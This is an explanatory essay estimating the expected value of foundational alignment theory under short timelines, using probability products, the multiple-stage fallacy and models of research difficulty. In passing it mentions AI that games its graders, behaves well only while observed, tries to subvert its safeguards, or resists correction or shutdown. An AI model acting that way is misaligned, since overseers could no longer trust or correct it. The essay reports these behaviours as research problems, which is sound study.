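# The expected value of foundational alignment research when AI timelines are short

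## What is foundational alignment research, and why try to put a value on it?

Foundational alignment research, or "theory" for short, is work on general theories of agents, reasoning and goals that aims to make advanced artificial intelligence understandable and safe. Its methods come mostly from mathematics and philosophy, and a typical result is a definition or a proof rather than an experiment. In the mid-2010s, theory made up a large part of the small field of AI safety. The field has since grown around machine learning, and theory is now a small part of it. Some former advocates of theory have concluded that powerful AI will arrive before the theory is ready. They may be right, but the work could still deserve more people or money, because a small chance of a very large benefit can be worth pursuing. Deciding whether it does requires estimating the work's expected value.

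### The alignment problem

Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. They start with a large network of adjustable numbers, score its outputs, and repeatedly change the numbers in whatever direction raises the score. The score only approximates what the engineers want. A system that learns to satisfy its graders can therefore look the same during training as one that learns to do the job, and the two may behave differently only in a situation that the training never covered. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but if a system outperforms its overseers at planning or persuasion, they might neither notice the problem nor be able to fix it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, define AI alignment as the technical problem of designing, training, inspecting and testing highly capable systems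 so that they produce "all and only the outcomes their creators want". Much of the difficulty is in producing only those outcomes. For example, a system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list could delete names from the list instead of getting patients treated.

### What theorists of agents study

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a chess program, or perhaps a future AI system that runs a company. Economists and computer scientists have formal models of agents, but those models rest on assumptions that no physical machine meets. The textbook agent is separate from its environment, interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs, and knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real AI system is a program on a computer inside the world it reasons about. People can copy it, edit it, or run it in advance to see what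 it will do, and it may one day write its own successor.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called its programme for doing without those assumptions "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD). Rice and Manheim list topics including realistic world models (how a system can represent a world that contains the system itself) and decision theory (how it should choose when others can predict or copy it). Two further topics are robust delegation (how an agent can trust a more capable successor) and subsystem alignment (how to keep the parts of an agent from working against the whole). The broader term "agent foundations" also covers groups that start from other problems. In *Agent foundations*, one researcher describes the aim as understanding a real-world phenomenon by almost exclusively mathematical methods. On this view, that is possible because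 agency does not depend on what an agent is made of. It is still an open question which mathematical objects capture agency.

Logical uncertainty, another HRAD topic, shows what the work is like. Suppose someone wants to know whether a particular thousand-digit number is prime. The rules of arithmetic already determine the answer. Standard probability theory requires probability 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every refutable one, but someone who has not yet done the calculation cannot tell which applies. They can still make a sensible estimate. Near a large number N, roughly one integer in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a thousand-digit number, ln N is about 2,300, which gives a starting probability of 1 in 2,300. Seeing from the last digit that the number is odd doubles the probability to 1 in 1,150, and checking that it is not divisible by 3 raises it to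 about 1 in 770. Each step changes the estimate without any new observation of the outside world. Research on logical uncertainty seeks a rule for making such changes for all mathematical statements at once, including those for which nobody has a handy theorem about frequencies.

The question matters for AI because any system that plans must estimate the results of computations it has no time to run, including the behaviour of other programs and its own later versions. Rice and Manheim count logical induction, a formalism that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, among the programme's results. It treats probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical statements, and sets the prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profit while risking a limited sum. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but HRAD researchers accept this because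 they first ask what good reasoning would be and leave efficiency for later.

### The argument for the work

The basic case starts from the premise that advanced AI will have enormous effects, and that beyond some level of capability people may no longer be able to correct a system or switch it off. Designers who lack a sound account of how such a system should reason and decide will make many mistakes, and even one that looks minor could cause a catastrophe. Engineers usually learn from failures, such as a bridge collapse, but that method works badly when the first serious failure may be beyond repair. Designers should therefore understand what they are building before they build it. The appeal of this approach is protection against failures that nobody has thought of, so the case does not depend on any specific failure that theorists have foreseen. Rice and Manheim report that proponents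 compare the present position to building a Moon rocket without having invented calculus, let alone orbital mechanics.

I find the diagnosis stronger than the cure.

A critic could accept every premise of this argument, including that ignorance is dangerous, and still doubt that HRAD is what will remove it. Machine-learning researchers might learn enough by experiment, or the theory might describe ideal agents so unlike trained networks that designers couldn't use it to foresee dangers. There are historical precedents for both sides. Maxwell's equations came before radio and made it possible. Steam engines, however, were in use for more than a century before physicists developed thermodynamics, and many boilers exploded during that time.

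Proponents also differ over what the theory has to deliver. Rice and Manheim distinguish four positions:

- **Incidental utility:** the research yields some useful insights, with no claim that it beats other research.
- **Deconfusion:** clearer concepts of agency are necessary for alignment, even if no exact theory ever emerges.
- **Precise specification:** the theory must be exact enough for people to build an advanced system from the ground up.
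- **Prediction:** the theory must be exact enough to foresee roughly how any system will act, including an opaque trained network.

Precise specification requires a theory that lets people understand and predict, to a satisfying degree, how at least one advanced system will act. Prediction requires a theory that does this for all advanced systems. A theory that achieves only precise specification helps if developers agree to build the kind of system it describes. Prediction is much harder for mathematicians to achieve, but it requires much less cooperation from developers. Anyone who estimates the value of theory therefore has to say which goal they mean. Researchers may find useful insights within a few years, but they may never find a theory of arbitrary agents.

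### Experiments and governance

Most alignment researchers work on models that already exist. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field's research agendas, puts the number of people who adjust models by optimising their outputs at more than 500 "in some sense". Others look inside trained networks for the structures that produce their behaviour. Those who study "control" assume that a model is trying to subvert its safeguards, and they design procedures to get useful work from it anyway. Empirical researchers find out quickly when they are wrong, but their findings about today's models may not carry over to later, more capable ones. Theorists hope for results that hold across designs, but they have no comparable way to discover their mistakes.

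Governance work covers the laws, agreements, institutions and public opinion that slow, halt or constrain AI development. A successful pause would provide more time, but someone would still have to work out how to make a powerful system safe.

### Expected value, marginal value and short timelines

The expected value of a project is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

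EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a project has a 2% chance of cutting the risk of a catastrophe from 20% to 10%, and otherwise has no effect. In expectation, it lowers the risk by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that comes to 16 million lives. This kind of calculation can make almost any project look worthwhile if the 2% is made up. Comparing foundational research with experiments and governance partly solves this problem. All three aim to prevent the same catastrophe, so the eight billion lives cancel out and only the probabilities are left to dispute.

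Marginal value is what one more unit of effort adds. If ten researchers have a 2% chance of success and eleven have a 2.1% chance, the average researcher accounts for about 0.2 percentage points, but the eleventh adds only 0.1. The second figure is the relevant one for a donor who can fund one more researcher. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, a discussion among researchers, one participant suggests that the field may be tractable because few person-hours have gone into it and there is little evidence so far that a good formalism is out of reach. If so, the next theorist could be worth a great deal. The small amount of work to date also fits a less encouraging explanation, which is that able people looked at the problems and chose to work on something else.

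The deadline for all this is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date it arrives. "Short timelines" has no agreed boundary, but here it means a distribution with at least half of its probability in the next ten years, that is, before late 2036. The case against theory is strongest when the median is five years away or less. Even then, some probability falls on later dates. Someone who gives 60% to the next ten years leaves 40% for later, and a project that pays off only after those ten years still has an expected value.

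### Who does the work, and who pays for it

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a count of organisations and their staff from September 2025, puts the AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents. About 600 are in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The analysis lists only three active groups under agent foundations: Dovetail Research with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. Those eight people make up a little over 1% of the technical total. It lists MIRI's ten-person technical team as closed in 2024, when MIRI turned to policy and public advocacy.

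Eight is surely too low, because the count leaves out people who work outside AI safety organisations, as one commenter objected, and puts the four staff of the Alignment Research Center under a separate theoretical heading. The *Shallow review* describes nine theoretical agendas, most of which seem to occupy between one and ten people each, so a few dozen theorists is a fair guess. It lists ten outputs in a year for agent foundations and 44 for sparse coding, a single technique for breaking a network's internal activity into recognisable features. These figures are good only for rough proportions, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and a reader from one of the groups covered found invented titles in that group's entry.

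Funding is less scarce than theorists. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026. The bulletin's estimates for all funders total $500 million to $600 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. Governments and companies also contribute. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has raised £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and received more than 800 applications for its first round of grants.

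None of these totals counts theory separately, and little of the money seems to have reached MIRI's former theorists. A commenter under a newsletter from MIRI (2024) reported that AFFINE, a network that sought money for several of them, had obtained only relatively small amounts. The theorists still had no institution of their own and were mostly applying for grants individually.

At an assumed $150,000 per researcher-year (one researcher working full-time for a year), a million dollars pays for between six and seven researcher-years. That would nearly double the eight-person headcount above for a year if spent on agent foundations, but it is less than a tenth of one percent of the $1.8 billion that funders may give to AI safety in 2026. People are harder to reassign than money, since someone gifted at logic may be mediocre at lobbying, so the best use of the next researcher may not be the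 best use of the next million dollars. In both cases, the question is whether another unit of effort would lower the risk of catastrophe most in theory, in experiments on existing models, or in governance.

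## How does multiplying probabilities give the value of theory?

Theory has a direct route to preventing a catastrophe. Theorists finish it before transformative AI arrives, it fits the systems that developers actually build, the developers use it, and the world ends up safer than it would otherwise have been. The simplest model of its value puts a number on each of these steps and multiplies them:

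V = M × A × U × G

M, the maturity factor, is the probability that the theory is finished enough to use before transformative AI arrives. A, the applicability factor, is the probability that a mature theory fits the systems actually built. U, the use factor, is the probability that developers use a theory that is both mature and applicable. G, the counterfactual gain, is how much using the theory lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the earlier example of a 2% chance of halving a 20% risk, M × A × U is 0.02 and G is 0.1, so V is 0.002.

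The multiplication of the three probabilities is exact as long as each one takes the earlier steps as given:

P(mature, fits and used) = P(mature) × P(fits, given mature) × P(used, given mature and fits)

The later terms are easy to get wrong because each assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A covers only the worlds in which theorists succeeded, so it shouldn't be set at 0.02 just because today's theory bears little resemblance to a language model. Those worlds are unusual. Perhaps AI took longer than most people expected, or agency turned out to be simpler than it looks now, and either would also make a fit more likely. Similarly, U concerns a theory that developers could use, whereas they may ignore decision theory today because it offers them nothing they can use.

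V is the value of the whole programme. An extra researcher mainly raises M, so we can calculate the value of adding one by replacing M with the increase in M and keeping the other factors the same.

### Why the gain must be counterfactual

A perfect theory is worth very little if AI would be safe without it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20% with no alignment research, and experiments on trained networks would reduce it to 5%. A theory that removed the remaining risk would have a G of 0.05. Crediting it with the full 20 percentage points would count the experimenters' work twice.

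Nick Bostrom made a general version of this point in his book *Superintelligence*, and Haggstrom (2014) defends it to fellow mathematicians in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*. On Bostrom's account, a discovery makes information available earlier, and its value is the value of having that information sooner. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, that value is small. *Superintelligence 29*, a set of reading-group notes on the same chapter, gives AI safety as a case where it is large, because the answers have a deadline. The deadline also makes the benefit all or nothing. If extra funding brought a finished theory forward from 2041 to 2039, the two years would matter by the direct route only if transformative AI arrived between those dates. Someone who thinks that has a 6% chance of happening should credit the funding with 0.06 of M.

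Haggstrom also found a puzzle in Bostrom's account. Two groups of mathematicians announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Suppose that they worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing to the first, and that the proof would have taken another ten years if neither group had worked on it. Each group's work is then worthless on Bostrom's account, because the other group would have produced the proof that day anyway. Yet together the two groups achieved something valuable, since they gave the world the proof ten years earlier.

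Even when the arithmetic is right, the values of separate groups need not add up to the value of the field. A donor deciding whether to fund one team of theorists should compare the world with that team to one where the other teams carry on without it, while a donor asking whether the field should exist at all has to imagine a world with none of the teams.

### Adding up over arrival dates

Every factor depends on when transformative AI arrives. Theorists who have 25 years can finish more than theorists who have three, and they can also watch what developers build and adapt to it. So the model needs a separate product for each arrival date t, weighted by the probability w(t) that the timeline gives to that date:

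V = Σ w(t) × M(t) × A(t) × U(t) × G(t)

The table shows this calculation for three possible dates. All the inputs are invented, but M rises roughly as it would if each doubling of total effort added the same amount to the chance of success. G is 1 for all three dates, so V is the probability that the theory matures, fits and gets used. Anyone with an estimate of the real gain can multiply V by it.

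| Arrival in | Weight | M | A | U | M × A × U | Weight × product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.0021 | 0.0006 |
| 10 years | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.0170 | 0.0068 |
| 25 years | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.0588 | 0.0176 |

The last column adds up to about 0.025, a one-in-forty chance. The 25-year case contributes about 70% of that total despite having less than a third of the weight, while the three-year case contributes under 3%. The product of the three factors is 28 times as high at 25 years as at three, because M is four times as high, A is three and a half times as high and U is twice as high.

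A tempting shortcut is to average each factor over the timeline first and multiply afterwards. The averages are 0.173 for M, 0.215 for A and 0.47 for U, and their product is only 0.017, about 30% too low. The shortcut fails because the factors rise together. For any two quantities,

average of the product = product of the averages + covariance

where the covariance is positive if the two tend to be high at the same time. In the example, M × A averages 0.045, whereas the two averages multiply to 0.037. High values of M are worth more than they look because they fall in the same futures as high values of A and U. G could pull the other way, since a problem that theorists can finish quickly may be one that somebody else would have solved.

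Someone with short timelines might assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the same three dates of three, ten and 25 years. The sum is then about 0.011, a little less than half the earlier figure for someone with longer timelines. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about M or A. The sum is also five times the 0.0021 they would get if they treated three years as certain, because more than half of the value comes from the 25-year case, even though they give it only a one in ten chance.

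### The multiple-stage fallacy

AI safety researchers tend to distrust estimates made by multiplying many probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and once the best-known advocate of its theoretical programme, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing the stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, multiplying them, and believing the tiny result. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online encyclopedia entry, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. A 50% chance of passing each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

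Arbital concedes that a low forecast in 2015 may still have been reasonable. Silver more likely erred in the last two stages. A candidate who has survived four stages against the odds is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and the estimate for the fifth should reflect that. Even people who know this rule find it hard to apply, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so every extra stage lowers the product, and they forget that an outcome can happen without one of the listed stages. Trump, for example, won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the contested convention in the sixth never took place. Yudkowsky called the whole approach "a doomed methodology" and advised abandoning it.

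A sceptic could easily do this to theory by splitting M into finding the right question, formalising it, proving the central results, dropping the unrealistic assumptions, extending the results to systems that learn, and writing it all up for engineers. Giving each stage a 50% chance sounds generous, but the product is 1.6%. That is less than a tenth of the 0.17 in the ten-year case, even though the sceptic has learned nothing new about the research. Using few factors limits the error. Someone who sets M, A and U each 30% too low gets about a third of the right answer, whereas the same error in each of ten stages would give less than 3% of it.

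Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), responding to Yudkowsky, who had cited his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) works as an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the steps before it and had looked for other routes to revival without finding a plausible one. He granted that it is hard to imagine oneself fully into a surprising future, but he thought that going through the steps protects people from the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long or difficult a project will be. He also pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step, which he said works much better than guessing the overall rate.

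The business example is an imperfect comparison, because a shop can count how many visitors put something in the basket and how many of those pay, and can correct its figures next month. Nobody has a similar record of how many theories of agency have matured. Estimating each probability separately still helps, because a single overall guess about theory would lack the same data and would also hide which part the guesser was unsure about.

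There is one real comparison between a product and a direct estimate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had argued from six premises for a 5% risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The forecasting company Good Judgment then asked superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, about the premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) reports that their median probabilities were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to about 0.2%, but the group's estimate for all six premises together was 1%. Someone worried that multiplying probabilities makes the result too low would expect a gap like this. Part of the gap could be an artefact, though, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of each person's own product, even if every forecaster is consistent.

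Multiplying probabilities can also give a large number. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of MIRI assigned three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which gave a 77% chance of catastrophe. He suspected this was still too low, partly because of the fallacy and partly because catastrophe could come by routes outside the three premises. But he took the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 77% as a sign that they disagreed about AI itself, and I think most disputes over the value of theory also reflect disagreements about AI itself. Two people who put A at 0.02 and 0.4 won't converge by changing the number of stages.

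A more recent exchange shows that merely saying one's probabilities are conditional does little to avoid the fallacy. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would cause extinction or permanent loss of control, by multiplying the chances that each of five safeguards or obstacles would fail. He knew about the fallacy, said that he had conditioned each stage on the ones before, and added that people also err by forgetting to multiply at all. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered that he had still committed the fallacy, because at each stage he fell back on general uncertainty instead of imagining the specific world in which the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms's counterexample splits the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a modest-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. This yields a 63% chance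 that everyone dies, without considering any particular year.

### Repairing the estimate

Conditioning properly means writing down what happened in the imagined world before estimating the next factor. For example, a few dozen theorists might have finished by 2036 because AI systems did most of the proofs. In that case, developers already have those systems and probably follow the results, which affects the estimate of U. Alternatively, the theorists might have finished because the field turned to a narrow mathematical problem that was solvable. Then M may be high, but A should be lower. Since the conditional estimate can move in either direction, it is a mistake to raise every later factor just because the earlier ones went well.

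It also helps to give each factor a range, which can change the expected value as well as the apparent precision. In the ten-year case, let M run from 0.05 to 0.4, A from 0.05 to 0.5 and U from 0.2 to 0.8. The product of the three lowest values is 0.0005, and the product of the three highest is 0.16, more than 300 times as much. Suppose the low, central and high values of each factor are equally likely. If the factors vary independently, the average product is 0.026. If all three are low, central or high together, it is 0.059, more than three times the central estimate of 0.017. Multiplying three typical values therefore gives a typical outcome, which may be well below the expected one.

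The third repair is to look for routes that skip a step. A half-finished theory might show experimenters which failure to test for, making M unnecessary. Regulators might require developers to build systems the theory covers, which would change A. Each genuine route adds to the total, but it is as tempting to pad the list of routes as the list of stages. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how this can make the total too high. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is just under 10%, but overestimating each chance at 5% raises the result to about 40%.

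One check on both errors is to estimate the opposite outcome as well, as the philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) proposes for AI catastrophe. Adding up the ways disaster could happen makes it look too unlikely, because the list will miss some of them. Adding up the ways humanity could survive makes disaster look too likely for the same reason. Dung treats the two results as a lower and an upper bound. Applied to theory, the product gives the lower bound, 0.025 in the first example. If listing the ways the work could fail to matter gave a 90% chance of failure, theory's chance of making a difference would lie between 2.5% and 10%. If the product were above 10%, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong. Both bounds depend on the probabilities behind them, and an inflated value for A would make the lower one unreliable.

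### Benefits and harms outside the product

Even a careful product covers only the direct route. A fuller account adds the value of clearer concepts (C) and of the researchers whom theory trains (R), and subtracts the harm it does (H):

Total value = V + C + R − H

Clearer concepts can be useful long before a theory is finished. Machine-learning researchers now run experiments on problems that theorists described years earlier, such as a system that behaves well only while it is observed. Officials also draw on these ideas in policy debates when they ask whether a developer could correct or shut down a system that resisted. The size of the benefit still depends on what would have happened without the theorists, because experimenters might have found the same problems themselves, perhaps a few years later.

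C, the benefit of clearer concepts, matters more as timelines shorten. If G is a more modest 0.1, the direct value is 0.0025 with the first set of weights and 0.0011 with the short-timeline weights. If clearer concepts also lower the risk by 0.001 on either timeline (again an invented number), they make up 29% of the combined benefit in the first case and 48% in the second. A funder of theory who expects short timelines may therefore be paying mostly for concepts, and should then prefer theorists who talk to experimenters and write for them.

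Training is harder to value. According to *Superintelligence 29*, Bostrom recommended building up a capable group of people who take the future seriously and can respond as new information arrives. That supports spending on people in general, but it doesn't show that theory trains them better than other work. A logician who spends two years on decision theory before moving to experiments on trained networks brings good habits but starts the experiments two years later. The case for theory as training is strongest for people who would never have entered AI safety except through mathematics. If trainees remain theorists, their later work already counts towards M and shouldn't count again towards R.

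Theory could also do harm by speeding up AI. A better account of planning or reasoning under limited computing power might help someone build a more capable planner. Defenders think the risk is low because proofs about idealised agents rarely help an engineer decide what to do next, and that seems right for most published work. But even a small effect on the timeline could matter, because it would affect everyone's safety work. Suppose theory shifts one percentage point of probability from arrival in 25 years to arrival in ten, and the earlier arrival carries a risk of catastrophe five percentage points higher. The expected harm is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, a fifth of theory's direct expected benefit of 0.0025.

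Bostrom's *Information Hazards* is about harm from true information. It sets aside harm from false information as mostly obvious, giving the example of someone who wrongly believes that a carcinogenic drug is safe. A safety proof whose assumptions fail in the real system would be dangerous in the same way, because developers might release a system that they would otherwise have held back.

The bare product gives a value of zero to cases where a mature theory doesn't fit, because A has failed. With A at 0.20, as in the ten-year case, a mature theory is four times as likely not to fit as to fit. Suppose developers rely on a misfitting theory one time in ten, and doing so raises the risk by five percentage points. The expected harm is 0.17 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.0007. The matching benefit, with G at 0.1, is 0.0017, so the harm cancels two-fifths of it. If developers relied on a misfitting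 theory one time in four, the harm would equal the benefit. Theorists can reduce this harm by stating their assumptions in terms that an engineer can check against a real system.

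## How likely is theory to mature before transformative AI?

In the example with three arrival dates, the maturity factor M had values of 7%, 17% and 28%. These values come from a model of research problems of unknown difficulty. The model is crude, but most disagreements about M are about one of its assumptions.

### Effort when the difficulty is unknown

Nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how much work it would take to build an economical fusion reactor or settle the Goldbach conjecture, an open question about prime numbers. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) proposes a way to estimate the chance of solving such problems. It gives each problem a threshold D, measured in resources such as researcher-years. The complete solution arrives when total effort reaches D, with no partial results before then. Since nobody knows D beforehand, the estimated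 chance of success still rises smoothly with effort.

How fast it rises depends on how belief spreads over the possible values of D. Cotton-Barratt has in mind cases where no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years, deserves more than about 30% of the probability. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the difficulty by ten, such beliefs form a broad, low hump. He replaces the hump with a flat box that runs from the lowest plausible difficulty x to the highest plausible difficulty y. In his illustration, the box is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. The chance that a total effort of z is enough is then the share of the box below z:

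P(D ≤ z) = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If the total effort needed for success is equally likely to fall within any doubling across some range, each doubling of effort within that range adds the same amount to the chance of success. This pattern is called logarithmic returns.

If people have already spent z₀ without success, D must be larger than z₀. Cutting off the part of the box below z₀ and rescaling the rest gives

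P(D ≤ z, given D > z₀) = log(z/z₀) / log(y/z₀)

To apply this to theory, suppose that its difficulty lies between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, that theorists have spent 300 so far, and that they add 50 a year. All four numbers are invented. After T years the total is 300 + 50T, so

M(T) = log₁₀((300 + 50T)/300) / log₁₀(100,000/300)

The denominator is 2.52. In ten years the total reaches 800 researcher-years and the numerator is 0.426, so M is 17%. The same calculation gives 7% for three years and 28% for 25. M grows by more than two percentage points a year at first and by less than one from the twelfth year on, because the 50 researcher-years added each year are a shrinking fraction of the total.

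The ten-year figure rises to 28% with a lower ceiling of 10,000 researcher-years and falls to 12% with a higher ceiling of a million. Someone who hopes only for clearer concepts of agency can reasonably set a lower ceiling than someone who wants a theory that predicts the behaviour of any advanced system.

### Objections to the flat box

Someone with no information about the scale of a problem would arrive at a slightly different curve, the Pareto distribution, which has no ceiling. If it starts at the same rate of success per researcher-year as the box, it gives 16% at ten years and 25% at 25 years, so the choice between the two curves hardly matters here.

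Both curves assume that the problem has a solution. When a commenter raised this, Cotton-Barratt agreed and suggested multiplying the result by the probability that the problem is solvable. Failure so far should lower that probability slightly. Suppose theorists began with 80% confidence that a mature theory is possible. The box gave them only a 16% chance of finishing within the first 300 researcher-years, so not finishing lowers their confidence to 77%. The ten-year figure for M then falls to 13%.

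A more damaging objection is that people usually know something about how close they are to solving a problem. The model gives theorists a 2.7% chance of finishing in the next year, which looks high for a field that hasn't settled its basic definitions. Cotton-Barratt makes the same point about fusion, where another $100 today clearly won't produce a reactor today. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) calls the model "essentially an ignorance prior" that should be dropped when the structure of the problem is known. When COVID-19 appeared, for example, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million obviously would not have vaccinated the world. If theorists could rule out success in the next three years, M would fall to 11% at ten years and 23% at 25 years.

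But a sceptic who thinks M is far lower has to make a strong claim. With the invented inputs, each doubling of effort adds about 12 percentage points, close to the 10% that *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* takes as its baseline. For theory to be a tenth as tractable as that baseline, a thousandfold increase in effort would have to yield only a one-in-ten chance of success. According to the essay, some problems are that hard, either because no solution exists or because nobody knows how to approach them. It illustrates the second case with Richard Hamming's explanation that physicists at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to begin. Theorists of agency have ways to begin, such as work on logical uncertainty, but it is much less clear that any of them leads to a finished theory.

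Some evidence beyond the argument from ignorance supports logarithmic returns. According to the same essay, mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while their own numbers grow exponentially, which implies that each doubling of effort has about the same chance of success. For whole fields, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found that first-rate discoveries accumulate at a steady rate while scientific resources grow exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States followed a similar pattern.

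Neither comparison fits theory well. A conjecture is already stated precisely, whereas theorists of agency are still looking for the right statement. Researchers in a field can solve its easy problems first, but a mature theory may depend on a few particular hard ones. Theory may benefit from being a new field. Cotton-Barratt also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of all contributors in mature fields but with the square root in new ones. If progress follows the square-root pattern, doubling a field's total effort increases its total progress by 41%, but it is unclear whether the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress.

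### Serial time

The calculation treats fifty people working for one year as equivalent to one person working for fifty years. That is wrong wherever each step of the research depends on the one before. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* describes a typical case, in which a researcher struggled to give an algorithm good statistical properties and then realised that it was too inflexible for realistic use. The researcher had to rethink the whole design, so the work on the easier parts was mostly wasted. More staff could have finished those parts sooner, but that would not have brought a working design any closer.

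Serial time is the calendar time that research needs however many people work on it. If theory needs at least eight more years, M is zero for arrival in three years and unchanged for arrival in ten or 25 years. Nobody knows the minimum serial time, so the last column of the table is based on equal chances of zero, eight and 20 years, and on the assumption that the minimum is unrelated to the total effort required.

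| Arrival in | Total researcher-years | M from effort alone | M with an 8-year minimum | M with an uncertain minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 450 | 7% | 0% | 2% |
| 10 years | 800 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| 25 years | 1,550 | 28% | 28% | 28% |

The uncertain minimum probably describes theory best, because the work is partly serial. Once theorists agree on a definition, many of them can prove things about it at once, and AI systems may speed that up. Finding the definition is harder to divide. People can try different candidates in parallel, but they often learn what is wrong with one only after someone has spent years working out its consequences, and the next candidate depends on what they learned.

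In the earlier example, an eight-year minimum would reduce the expected value of theory very little. The scenario where transformative AI arrives in three years contributed under 3% of the total value with the first set of weights, and about 14% with the short-timeline weights. The reduction is larger for people who put nearly all their probability on the next few years.

### Do conceptual breakthroughs come suddenly?

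A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update thinks researchers could solve technical alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years and "perhaps much sooner". The commenter argues that conceptual progress rarely looks steady from outside. Someone pursues an odd idea for a while, then presents it, and it suddenly makes sense to everyone else. The commenter's examples are Einstein's 1905 papers, Newton's "year of wonders" and Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

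These histories support only part of the claim. Darwin had the idea of natural selection by 1838 and published the *Origin* in 1859. Newton did his early work on gravity in 1665 and 1666 but didn't publish the *Principia* until 1687. Einstein wrote up special relativity within weeks, but by his own account he had been puzzling over the underlying problem for ten years, since he was sixteen. General relativity took him another ten. Not all of that time was necessary, since Darwin spent eight years of it studying barnacles, but the breakthroughs were much less sudden than they seemed to readers. The sample is also biased, because it consists of three of the most successful scientists in history and leaves out everyone who spent years on an odd idea and came away with nothing.

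Suddenness doesn't by itself raise M, because every solution in Cotton-Barratt's model arrives all at once, and the 17% already allows for that. But the examples show that a lack of visible progress is weak evidence that success is far away. This weakens the case for ruling out success in the next three years, and so for reducing the 17% to 11%.

The commenter also argues that perhaps only 10 to 20 people have developed original lines of attack, many of them with similar assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists shared a belief in absolute rest, and searched for the ether for decades. Theory could therefore be more neglected than the count of researcher-years suggests. But suppose only a third of theorists' work, past and future, addresses the problem. The relevant effort then grows from 100 to 267 researcher-years over ten years, instead of from 300 to 800. The ratio is the same, but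 M falls to 14% because less of the box has been ruled out. The shortage of original work is encouraging only if a larger share of future work is original.

### What a failed approach tells theorists

When an approach fails, it may have been bad, or it may have been a good approach to a very hard problem. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who can't tell which. At any time the solver can spend resources to think of a new approach, which is either valid or flawed. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a valid one succeeds at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy.

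If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to give each approach a fixed amount of effort, then move on and never return. If the difficulty is unknown, failure on a second approach should change the solver's estimate of the first. In one of Wu's illustrations, half of all approaches are valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a valid approach succeeds twice as fast on an easy problem. After one unit of fruitless work on the first approach, the solver should give it a 20.1% chance of being valid. After another fruitless unit on a second approach, the first approach's chance rises to 20.8%, because the chance that the problem is hard has risen from 55% to 59%. Wu shows that this small increase changes the best policy. The solver should return to old approaches alongside the newer one, and work longer on the existing set each time before looking for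 another.

MIRI concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, shifted its main effort to more engineering-heavy work in 2017, and said in 2020 that this later push had "largely failed". By Wu's reasoning, the second disappointment counts slightly in favour of agent foundations while making alignment as a whole look harder. It may justify revisiting the old work, though it gives no reason to expect results soon.

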